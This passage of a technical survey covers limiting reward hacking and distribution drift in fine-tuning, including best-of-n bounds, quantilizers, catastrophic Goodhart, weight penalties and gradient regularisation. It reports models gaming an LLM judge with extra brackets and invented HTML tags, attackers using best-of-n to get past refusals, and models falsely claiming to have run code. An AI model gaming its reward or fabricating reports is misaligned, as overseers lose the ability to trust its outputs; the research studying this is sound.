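If the reference produces an output y with probability π₀(y), then n samples contain y on average n·π₀(y) times. Best-of-n can return y only if at least one sample is y, and the probability of that is at most the average count. Hence

π(y) ≤ n · π₀(y).

The same limit applies to any set of outputs, such as all images with a particular defect. Since every output comes from the reference, the KL divergence is finite even for a generator whose images lie on a low-dimensional surface.

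*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probability π(y) that best-of-n returns output y, when no two outputs have the same score. If F(y) is the chance that a reference output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower, then π(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ. In the three-answer example, best-of-n returns A only if all n samples are A, which has probability 0.9ⁿ, and returns C if at least one sample is C, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that B deserves its reward of 0.69 but C is worthless.

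| n | A | B | C | KL (nats) | ln n − (n−1)/n | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.304 | 0.039 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.185 | 0.666 | 0.149 | 1.44 | 1.84 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 4.60 | 5.91 | 0.00 |

The sixth column is an upper bound on the divergence. To derive it, rank the reference's outputs by score and let u be the percentile of a sample, as a number between 0 and 1. An output with probability 0.09 covers an interval of length 0.09. For a single sample, u is uniform. The highest of n percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its divergence from the uniform distribution is

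∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1)·E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u is −1/n. The percentile determines the output, so by the data-processing inequality the divergence between the outputs is no larger.

Many papers had treated this expression as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. If the reference has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as n increases. The bound is loose whenever the top-scoring output is common enough to appear repeatedly among the n samples, as with multiple-choice answers. If no output has a probability above δ, the gap between the bound and the true divergence is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁹, which is realistic for long texts, the gap is at most about 0.002 nats. Beirami and colleagues also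 propose a closer estimate, but it requires the reference's probability for the chosen output, which an image generator does not supply.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a related rule called a *quantilizer*. It ranks outputs by proxy reward and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If h(y) is the harm an output does, and h is never negative, then

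E_π[h] = Σ π(y)·h(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(y)·h(y).

A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times the reference's expected harm, and one that samples from the top 1% does at most a hundred times, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. These bounds hold without anyone having to specify what the harm is. Best-of-n likewise does at most n times the reference's expected harm.

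In the three-answer example, B and C make up exactly the top 10%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 returns B 90% of the time and C 10%. Best-of-10 returns C about as often but also returns A 35% of the time.

Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an online introduction, suggest building a quantilizer for a language model by drawing N outputs and picking one at random from the best k. Each sample has at most a 1/k chance of being returned, so no output becomes more than N/k times as likely as under the reference model. For example, picking from the best 10 of 100 outputs makes no output more than 10 times as likely.

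Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy when all we know about the hidden harm is its average under the reference. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a strategy gives some action much more weight than the reference does, all of the hidden harm might lie in that action. An agent that maximises reward minus a penalty on rarity has this weakness because it tends to settle on a single action.

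The guarantee on overall performance also requires that whatever the proxy leaves out cannot make an action arbitrarily better (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). Otherwise, the reference's average could look acceptable only because rare, very large hidden benefits offset frequent hidden harms, and a quantilizer might discard the benefits while keeping the harms.

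Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, with human demonstrations as the reference. The quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy in all three. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations on Hopper, which involves controlling a one-legged robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

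### Ratio caps and KL budgets

A cap on the ratio π/π₀ is stricter than a limit on KL divergence. If no ratio exceeds n, the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio under π, cannot exceed ln n. But a small KL divergence still allows a very large ratio for a rare output. The table shows how common an event with a reference probability of one in a million can become under best-of-n, and under a KL limit alone, set equal to the best-of-n bound.

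| n | KL budget (nats) | Most allowed by best-of-n | Most allowed by the KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.0016% | 17% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.01% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.1% | 48% |

In the worst case shown in the last row, the event becomes about 480,000 times as likely under the KL budget.

The tilted distribution also has a ratio cap when the reward is bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model. At β = 0.1 that is about 22,000, so the cap is rarely strict enough to be useful. It also applies only at the optimum, which a training run may not reach.

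### Catastrophic Goodhart

If the reward is unbounded, a KL penalty can fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards whose distribution under the reference has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). They prove that if such a reward has a finite mean, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

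The proof raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c, and lets t grow. Suppose the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and c = 10. The average reward then rises by about 15 whatever the value of t, but the divergence shrinks:

| t | Reference probability of a reward above t | New probability | Ratio | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 10⁵ | 1.06 |
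| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 10⁷ | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 10¹³ | 0.0003 |

The divergence is roughly the new probability times the logarithm of the ratio. This logarithm grows more slowly than t for a heavy tail. With an exponential tail, e^(−t), the logarithm grows in proportion to t, and the divergence would stay near 10 nats.

If the heavy tail comes from the proxy's errors and the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the reference earns about the same true reward as the reference, even though training has greatly raised its proxy reward. The tilted distribution does not help, because its normalising constant Z is infinite for every β when the proxy reward has a heavy tail.

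Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true reward at the optimum grows without limit as β falls to zero if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

The failure theorem does not assume independence, but it proves only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. A model with a limited context also has finitely many possible outputs, so its reward cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, though it can look that way over the range that matters.

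Tests of two open reward models found little sign of heavy-tailed scores. Scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, which implies a light tail. The results for random tokens were less clear for one of the models. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time, its divergence would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find worse cases, and the models tested are far smaller than current ones.

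Best-of-n sampling rules out the construction because it caps the probability ratio at n. The last row of the table requires a ratio of 10¹³, but the maximum under best-of-1,000 is 1,000. For a fixed n, the proxy's average absolute error is at most n times its average under the reference, so it cannot grow without limit.

However, a cap does not guarantee that the true reward improves. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a policy that samples from the reference but keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward falls back to the reference's as the threshold rises, because nearly every output that passes owes its high score to error.

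### How best-of-n gets worse as n grows

Best-of-n can hack the reward even when errors have light tails. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this hacking to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. With more samples, the top score is more likely to be an overestimate. In the three-answer example, the true reward rises until n is about 25 and then falls towards zero as best-of-n selects C more often. Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n increases, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

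The ratio cap limits how much damage the reward model's errors can do. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error over the reference's outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the reference, so the mean squared error is at most n·ε² and the average error is at most √n·ε. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the limit on the average error is 0.4 at n = 16. At n = 100 the limit is 1, which is already the largest possible error, so it gives no information. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some cases the loss grows at about this rate.

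### Softer and more pessimistic selection

*Soft best-of-n* picks among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as n grows, the result approaches the tilted distribution, the optimum of KL-penalised training. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence from the tilted distribution to the soft best-of-n distribution is at most

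(1/n) · sinh²(1/(2β)).

At β = 0.2 and n = 100, this bound is 0.37 nats. At β = 0.1, a developer would need about 15,000 samples to get the same bound. So for moderate values of β, a developer can approximate KL-penalised training without computing a divergence or changing any weights, and the cap of n still holds.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft selection on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after altering the scores so that the proxy and true rewards moved in opposite directions among the top 5%. With the best value of β, soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Finding that value requires a sample of true reward scores, which a developer might get from a more expensive judge. If the proxy is misleading throughout, the best setting ignores it and returns an ordinary reference output.

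Huang and colleagues' method, *inference-time pessimism*, replaces the exponential weights with linear ones. It aims for the distribution

π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − h)/β),

where the threshold h makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimum when the penalty is a χ² divergence, the kind that Laidlaw and colleagues used for occupancy measures. In the three-answer example at β = 1, C gets a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.40 under the KL penalty. The procedure estimates h from N samples, then accepts each sample with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first one accepted. The largest ratio depends mainly on β, so drawing more samples does not keep increasing the drift.

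They compared it with best-of-n on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, using Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the reference, 8,192 samples per problem and four reward models of increasing size. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference, with the reported uncertainty.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 0.87 ± 0.94 |
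| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 5.61 ± 0.92 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 12.03 ± 0.90 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.12 ± 0.96 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |

With the weakest reward model, pessimism prevented the loss but gained almost nothing over the reference. With the two largest reward models, ordinary best-of-n did about as well as pessimism. The results for pessimism use the best β for each case, which a developer could find only by measuring accuracy.

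Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this method too conservative because it penalises every unusual response, even those the reward model scores accurately. Their alternative, *caution*, estimates how unfamiliar each response is to the reward model. They train a small network on ordinary responses from the reference model to predict the output of one of the reward model's internal layers. The network predicts poorly on responses unlike its training data, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from each response's reward score and select the response with the highest result.

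The tests of caution used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the reference and OASST as the reward model. The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems. Each cell gives the peak accuracy over all values of n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
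| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K but a much smaller share of the decline on benchmarks the network had not seen. On those, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar response worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse. A network trained to predict random features instead of the reward model's features did much worse, reaching at most 74.9% on GSM8K at n = 512.

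The small network is imperfect too, and a large enough search may find responses on which both it and the reward model are wrong. The cap of n does not depend on the network, because the cautious method still chooses among n samples from the reference.

### Costs and loss of the guarantee

Best-of-n needs n outputs and n scores for every answer, so best-of-1,000 takes a thousand times as much compute to generate an answer. Blockwise selection instead picks the best of several continuations every few tokens. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples. But each block multiplies the cap, so the limit on the whole answer becomes much weaker.

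The guarantee is relative to the reference, so if 1% of the reference's outputs are harmful, best-of-16 can raise that to nearly 15%, and best-of-100 to 63%, as with answer C. Selection also weakens safety training that makes a harm rare but not impossible. Attackers already use best-of-n to get around a model's refusals, according to Beirami and colleagues.

If an agent takes the best of n proposed actions at each of T steps, the per-step caps multiply, so a whole episode can become up to nᵀ times as likely as under the reference. Suppose the proxy score is highest for every step of the earlier ten-step sequence, in which the reference takes each step with probability 1/4. With best-of-4 selection, the agent takes each step with probability 0.68 and completes the sequence in 2.2% of episodes instead of about one in a million.

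Selecting among n complete episodes keeps the cap at n. The agent has to run all n in a sandbox, because discarding an episode cannot undo effects such as a sent email. If a harm builds up over several episodes, the caps still multiply across them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to multi-step decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes costs are independent.

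Developers often avoid repeated sampling by training a new model on the selected outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2. The new model no longer chooses among the reference's samples, so the ratio of its probabilities to the reference's has no cap. It may imitate common outputs well and still give some rare output a far higher probability than the reference does, and no practical number of samples would reveal this. Carey's quantilizers were also networks trained on the selected demonstrations, and he notes that such a network may not meet the theoretical guarantee.

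Even if the new model imitates the selected samples perfectly, the cap on how much more likely an output can become holds for only one round. If the developer then uses the new model as the reference and repeats the process, after five rounds of best-of-16 an output can be up to 16⁵, or about a million, times as likely as it was under the original model.

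## Keeping the weights close to where they started

Selecting among the reference's outputs leaves the model unchanged but requires more compute for every answer. A developer who wants to train the model can instead limit how far its weights move. Anyone with the original and fine-tuned weights can compute the distance between them, even for a one-step generator that gives no probabilities. But this distance is a poor measure of how much the outputs have changed.

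### Four ways to restrict the weights

Let θ₀ be the initial weights, θ the current ones and δ = θ − θ₀ the change. Developers restrict δ in several ways:

- A *squared-distance penalty* subtracts λ‖δ‖² from the reward, where λ sets its strength.
- *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains only an added product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.
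- *Weight averaging* goes only part of the way from the old weights to the new ones, using θ₀ + αδ with α between 0 and 1.
- A *Fisher-weighted penalty* counts a change more heavily if it has a larger effect on the model's output probabilities.

### The divergence for a small change

The Fisher-weighted penalty comes from a second-order expansion. For a small δ,

log π(y) ≈ log π₀(y) + δᵀg(y) + ½ δᵀH(y)δ,

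where g is the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives, both at θ₀. Averaging over the reference's outputs gives

KL(π₀‖π) ≈ −δᵀE[g] − ½ δᵀE[H]δ.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so E[g] = Σ ∇π₀ = 0. Differentiating again gives E[H] = −E[ggᵀ], and therefore

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = E[ggᵀ].

F is the *Fisher information matrix*. The reverse divergence has the same approximation, because the two directions differ only in higher-order terms.

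A plain squared distance is proportional to this expression only if F is the same in every direction. Suppose the weights in the three-answer example are the three scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The formula gives 0.011 nats for raising A's score by 0.5 from the reference and 0.001 nats for raising C's by the same amount. Raising all three scores by 0.5 does not change the probabilities, but the squared-distance penalty for doing so is three times as large as for raising A's or C's score alone.

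*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same expansion to reinforcement learning on language models. It argues that an update changes the policy mainly through its component along the directions with the largest Fisher eigenvalues. The rest of the update adds to the weight distance but has little effect on the outputs.

The approximation is inaccurate when a rare output becomes common. Fine-tuning raises B's score by 0.69 and C's by 4.28. The formula gives a divergence of 0.11 nats, but the true reverse divergence is 1.19 nats. The estimate is too low because F is an average over the reference's outputs, and only 1% of those are C.

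For models without densities, the more basic problem is that F is built from log-likelihood gradients. A developer who cannot compute log π(y) for a distilled generator cannot compute its gradient either. If the outputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, a finite F may not exist. In the two-segment example, F is finite only if the developer adds noise to both models' outputs. F then equals 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation the developer chose for the noise.

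The full matrix is too large to store even for a language model, since a billion weights would give it 10¹⁸ entries. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method against forgetting, usually keeps only the diagonal, so it ignores how changes combine. For example, when all three scores rise by 0.5, the diagonal gives 0.023 nats instead of zero.

### Why the distance can mislead

A ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Suppose a developer multiplies the weights and biases that feed a ReLU layer by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10. If each layer's weights have a norm of 50, the weights move by about 450, but the model's outputs stay the same because the two changes cancel.

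Large changes to a language model's weights can also leave its outputs unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rotated a model's weights without changing its function, to study which weights reinforcement learning changes.

A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on the output. A language model computes a token's score, or *logit*, by multiplying its final hidden state by that token's row in the output matrix. If the hidden state has norm 50 and the row changes by a vector of norm 0.2 in the same direction, the logit rises by 0.2 × 50 = 10. This multiplies the token's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises a probability of one in a million to about 2%. The squared distance between the old and new weights is 0.04, compared with about 200,000 in the ReLU example.

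The Fisher-weighted penalty also misses this change. At this hidden state, the formula gives 0.00005 nats, while the true reverse divergence is 0.19 nats. The gap is large because the token was very rare under the reference model.

*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) shows that if the divergence is at most K, each weight update has a norm of at most roughly √(2K/μ), where μ describes how steeply the divergence rises with the weights. A developer who limits the weight change needs the converse, but a small weight change does not imply a small divergence. Even the paper's bound needs assumptions, because rescaling the ReLU layers changes the weights without increasing the divergence.

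### What LoRA restricts

Changing one row of the output matrix is a rank-one change, so even the smallest LoRA adapter on that matrix can do it. LoRA limits the directions in which each matrix can change, but not how far it moves or how strongly the change affects the outputs. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that rank-one adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning. LoRA alone also gave little protection in Eyring and colleagues' experiment, where low-rank fine-tuning without a penalty made their one-step image generator worse at following prompts.

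Which numbers training adjusts can matter far more than how many. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, froze A and trained only 10,000 entries of B, out of about 20 million adapter parameters. They chose the entries either at random or by how consistently their gradients pointed in one direction. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K's mathematics problems after reinforcement learning:

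| Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5% |
| 10,000 random entries | 9.8% |
| 10,000 entries chosen by gradient | 64.2% |
| Full LoRA | 62.8% |

Under reinforcement learning, the chosen entries moved only 1.4 to 2.1 times as far as random ones. The two sparse runs would have looked equally safe under a limit on the number of trained parameters, and only modestly different under a limit on distance.

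Limiting the number of trained parameters may also be least effective against the behaviours that worry developers most. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares behaviours that a model already has in hidden form with behaviours it has to learn. Training 5% of the parameters of Gemma3-27b-it made it express emotional distress about as much as training all of them did. Teaching it to answer English questions in modern Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%.

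Qwen3.6-35B-A3B showed a similar pattern. Earlier researchers had found prompts that made it claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the paper's score for recovering a behaviour was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two. It was therefore hard to teach these models new behaviours with a small parameter budget, but much easier to bring out behaviours they already had.

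An adapter's starting values also affect how far the model drifts. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts the adapter from the largest components of the original weight matrix. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* reports that this leads to reward collapse in reinforcement learning. OLoRA, which removes the scaling by component size, had a substantially smaller KL divergence than PiSSA and a later, weaker collapse. A developer who reports only an adapter's rank therefore leaves out relevant information.

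### Averaging with the initial weights

For small changes, the divergence is approximately quadratic in δ, so averaging that keeps half of the change leaves about a quarter of the divergence. A developer can test several values of α without training again.

This rule can fail completely for large changes. The ReLU network and its rescaled copy have identical outputs, but averaging their weights multiplies the original network's first layer by 5.5 and its second by 0.55, which makes the output about three times as large. If the outputs are the scores in the three-answer example, the averaged model gives A 99.9% of the time instead of 90%. Fine-tuning is unlikely to rescale layers this much, but the example shows that an averaged model's behavior need not fall between that of the two models that were averaged.

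A developer can instead mix the models' outputs, answering each request with the fine-tuned model with probability α and with the reference otherwise. The mixture's divergence from the reference is then at most α times the fine-tuned model's, a guarantee that mixing weights does not give. If the fine-tuned model's divergence is infinite, the mixture's is too, but a behaviour that only the fine-tuned model shows is still α times as likely as it would be under that model alone. The developer has to keep both models available, and users get the benefits of fine-tuning only part of the time.

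### Reward-Instruct's weight penalty

Reward-Instruct, which removed the divergence term from the training of few-step image generators, relies on a squared-distance penalty instead. Luo and colleagues start the generator from the weights ψ of a pretrained diffusion model and minimise

ω‖θ − ψ‖² − (weighted sum of rewards) + (guidance loss).

The penalty needs neither an image density nor an auxiliary diffusion model. Training uses prompts from the JourneyDB collection but no images. The method rescales the rewards so that none dominates the gradient, and randomly varies how much fresh noise the generator adds between steps. The guidance loss uses the frozen diffusion model to pull the images towards their prompts.

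Luo and colleagues call the weight penalty indispensable. When they removed it, the generator could easily converge on bad images even with several rewards. The evidence is a comparison of unscored sample images made from the same noise, so it does not show how much drift the penalty prevents. Combining rewards also helped. With only a small weight penalty, single rewards gave poor images, but a combination of three gave reasonable ones.

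The penalty did not stop the image statistics from shifting when a second version of the method strengthened the reward signal by also rewarding the intermediate steps. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, this version raised the HPS v2.1 preference score from 33.7 to 34.4, but it also raised FID from 33.8 to 37.5, which means the images became statistically less similar to real ones.

It is also unclear what staying close to ψ preserves. The developer trusts those weights when the diffusion model runs for 25 steps, but Reward-Instruct uses them in a four-step generator, which would make different images even if the weights were unchanged. The published abstract of *Reward-Instruct* describes training as sampling from a "reward-tilted parameter distribution". This resembles the tilted distribution from KL-penalised training, but it is over weights rather than images, so it does not limit how much more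 likely an image can become.

If the reference is also a few-step generator, the developer can give both generators the same noise and prompt and compare their outputs directly. The average distance between the paired images is at least as large as the transport distance between the two image distributions, so penalising it limits drift in transport distance. Rescaling a layer without changing the outputs adds no penalty. Like other limits on transport distance, this penalty gives little weight to rare changes.

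### How well weight distance predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested how well weight distance predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each measure of change in the model, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explained.

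| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations | 0.52–0.55 |

Some networks' weights moved far without the network forgetting, while other networks forgot after small changes. The Fisher weights helped but left over 40% of the variation in forgetting unexplained, even though Shenfeld and colleagues calculated them on inputs from the earlier task. Forward KL tracked forgetting almost perfectly here, so the measures of weight change cannot have tracked forward KL closely either.

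These figures come from a small network, and KL is a weaker predictor for language models. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, its R² was 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and the drop in performance on other tasks, or an R² of about 0.27. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset but often negative on another. There were only six results for each combination of model and task. Developers should therefore directly test the abilities that matter, whichever distance measure they use in training.

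Counting how many weights have changed is even less informative. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with at most 19% for supervised fine-tuning. Much of this difference comes from bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so it rounds away small updates. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a more precise format, the models performed the same, but their weights no longer stayed unchanged.

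### Gradient regularisation

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, does not limit the distance at all. It steers training towards regions where the proxy reward changes little when the weights change, on the theory that the proxy is more accurate there. With the loss L = −E[r], the method minimises L + (γ/2)‖∇L‖². Differentiating the second term directly would require second derivatives, so the method estimates its gradient from two ordinary gradients:

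1. Generate outputs, score them and compute the gradient g₁ = ∇L(θ).
2. Move the weights temporarily to θ + ε·g₁, where the reward is slightly lower.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ there, using the same outputs and scores.
4. Restore the weights and update them by θ ← θ − η·( g₁ + γ·(g₂ − g₁)/ε ), where η is the learning rate.

If the reward surface is nearly flat around θ, the two gradients are almost equal and the extra term has little effect. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001. With these equal values, g₁ cancels and the update uses only g₂, apart from clipping of large gradients.

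The argument that this reduces reward hacking has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient leads training to *flat* maxima, where a small change in the weights costs little proxy reward.
2. At a flat maximum, two similar outputs rarely get very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward never differs much between similar outputs, a large gap in the proxy reward must be an error. Having fewer such gaps therefore removes one source of error.

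The last step has an explicit bound. Suppose that the true rewards of two outputs within distance d of each other differ by at most M, and let P be the probability that two sampled outputs are within d but differ in proxy reward by more than K, where K is above M. The proxy's loss at predicting preferences then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

2·( σ(K) − σ(M) )² · P,

where σ is the logistic function. With M = 1, K = 4 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013.

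The second step assumes continuous outputs from a Gaussian distribution with fixed spread, and a proxy reward that varies smoothly. Language models don't obviously satisfy either condition, because text is discrete and has no natural distance. The assumption about the true reward is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The bound shows that sharp differences imply errors, but a reward without them may still be inaccurate.

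### Results with and without a KL penalty

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with either a rule or another language model checking the answers. The language-model judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. They also trained models to follow the instructions in the AlpacaFarm dataset, using a learned reward model. The table gives the accuracy on GSM8K and the win rate against reference responses on AlpacaFarm, both in per cent.

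| Task and model size | Before | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

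The advantage was largest with the judge, which was the easiest reward to exploit. Without regularisation, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5B model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so a rise may be a warning sign.

The KL penalty might have performed better with a different setup. On GSM8K, the researchers set β to 0.05 without tuning it, though they did not tune γ either. For the 3B model on AlpacaFarm, they tried two values of β. They also put the penalty in the loss, whereas Shah and colleagues got better models by putting the K1 estimator in the reward. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the final answers, so part of the gain could reflect GPT-4.1-Nano's particular preferences.

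Gradient regularisation adds little training time for language models. In one setup, it lengthened the weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step.

All these results measure performance on the training task. The update rule doesn't use the reference model, so a model can move any distance through flat regions, and it can lose its safety training as it moves if the proxy reward doesn't measure safety.

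### Reference resets

GARDO's *reference resets*, which replace the reference in the KL penalty with the current model every so often, also work for language models. If training reaches the optimum each time, k rounds at penalty weight β lead to

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( k·r(y)/β ),

which is the tilted distribution for a single round at β/k. In the three-answer example, four rounds at β = 2 have the same result as one round at β = 0.5, and C's probability rises from 1% to 98%. At the end of the fourth round, the measured penalty is only 0.10 nats, because it compares the model with the result of the third round. The divergence from the original reference is 4.39 nats. A developer who uses resets should therefore keep the original model and measure the distance from it separately.

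Resets can still improve the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. Resetting every 200 steps raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1% and that of Qwen2.5 0.5B from 54.1% to 70.2%. It made no real difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B (82.0% compared with 82.5%).

Resets shift the final optimum as a weaker penalty would, but they did better than either a smaller constant β or one that decreased on the matching schedule. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness. Within each round, the gradient norm first jumped and then fell, and the reward model's error fell with it, so the next round started where the reward model was more accurate. Resets were less reliable on AlpacaFarm, where the 3B model won 49.2% of comparisons with them and 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty.

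Elastic Reset, an earlier method by Noukhovitch and others, keeps a running average of the weights during training. It periodically replaces the model with that average and restarts the average from the original weights. This pulls the model back towards its starting point, whereas a reference reset moves the starting point forward.

### Flat rewards and models without densities

Gradient regularisation could also work for a one-step generator if the reward is differentiable. The developer can backpropagate the reward's gradient through the image to the weights, so neither g₁ nor g₂ requires a density. Both gradients would use the same noise vectors and prompts. The second gradient would take up a larger share of the compute in each training step than it does for a language model, because a one-step generator makes an image in a single pass.

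An image generator's outputs are continuous, which fits the theory better than text does, but the proof assumes a Gaussian spread that a deterministic generator lacks. Ackermann and colleagues tested only language models, so the case for image generators is based on the update rule rather than on experimental results.

They also warn that the method may favour maxima that are flat but wrong, which could even cause reward hacking. A low gradient norm would then be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments, but Eyring and colleagues' redness reward shows how it could happen. Similar images always get similar redness scores, so this reward has no sharp peaks for gradient regularisation to avoid. A generator could still exploit it by turning every image plain red.

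## Deciding when to stop training

Training on an imperfect reward often improves a model for a while and then makes it worse. The proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. Stopping near the peak avoids the decline, and any developer who saves checkpoints can do it, whatever the type of model. The peak is hard to find, however, especially when nobody can measure how far the model has moved from its reference.

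### The overoptimisation curve

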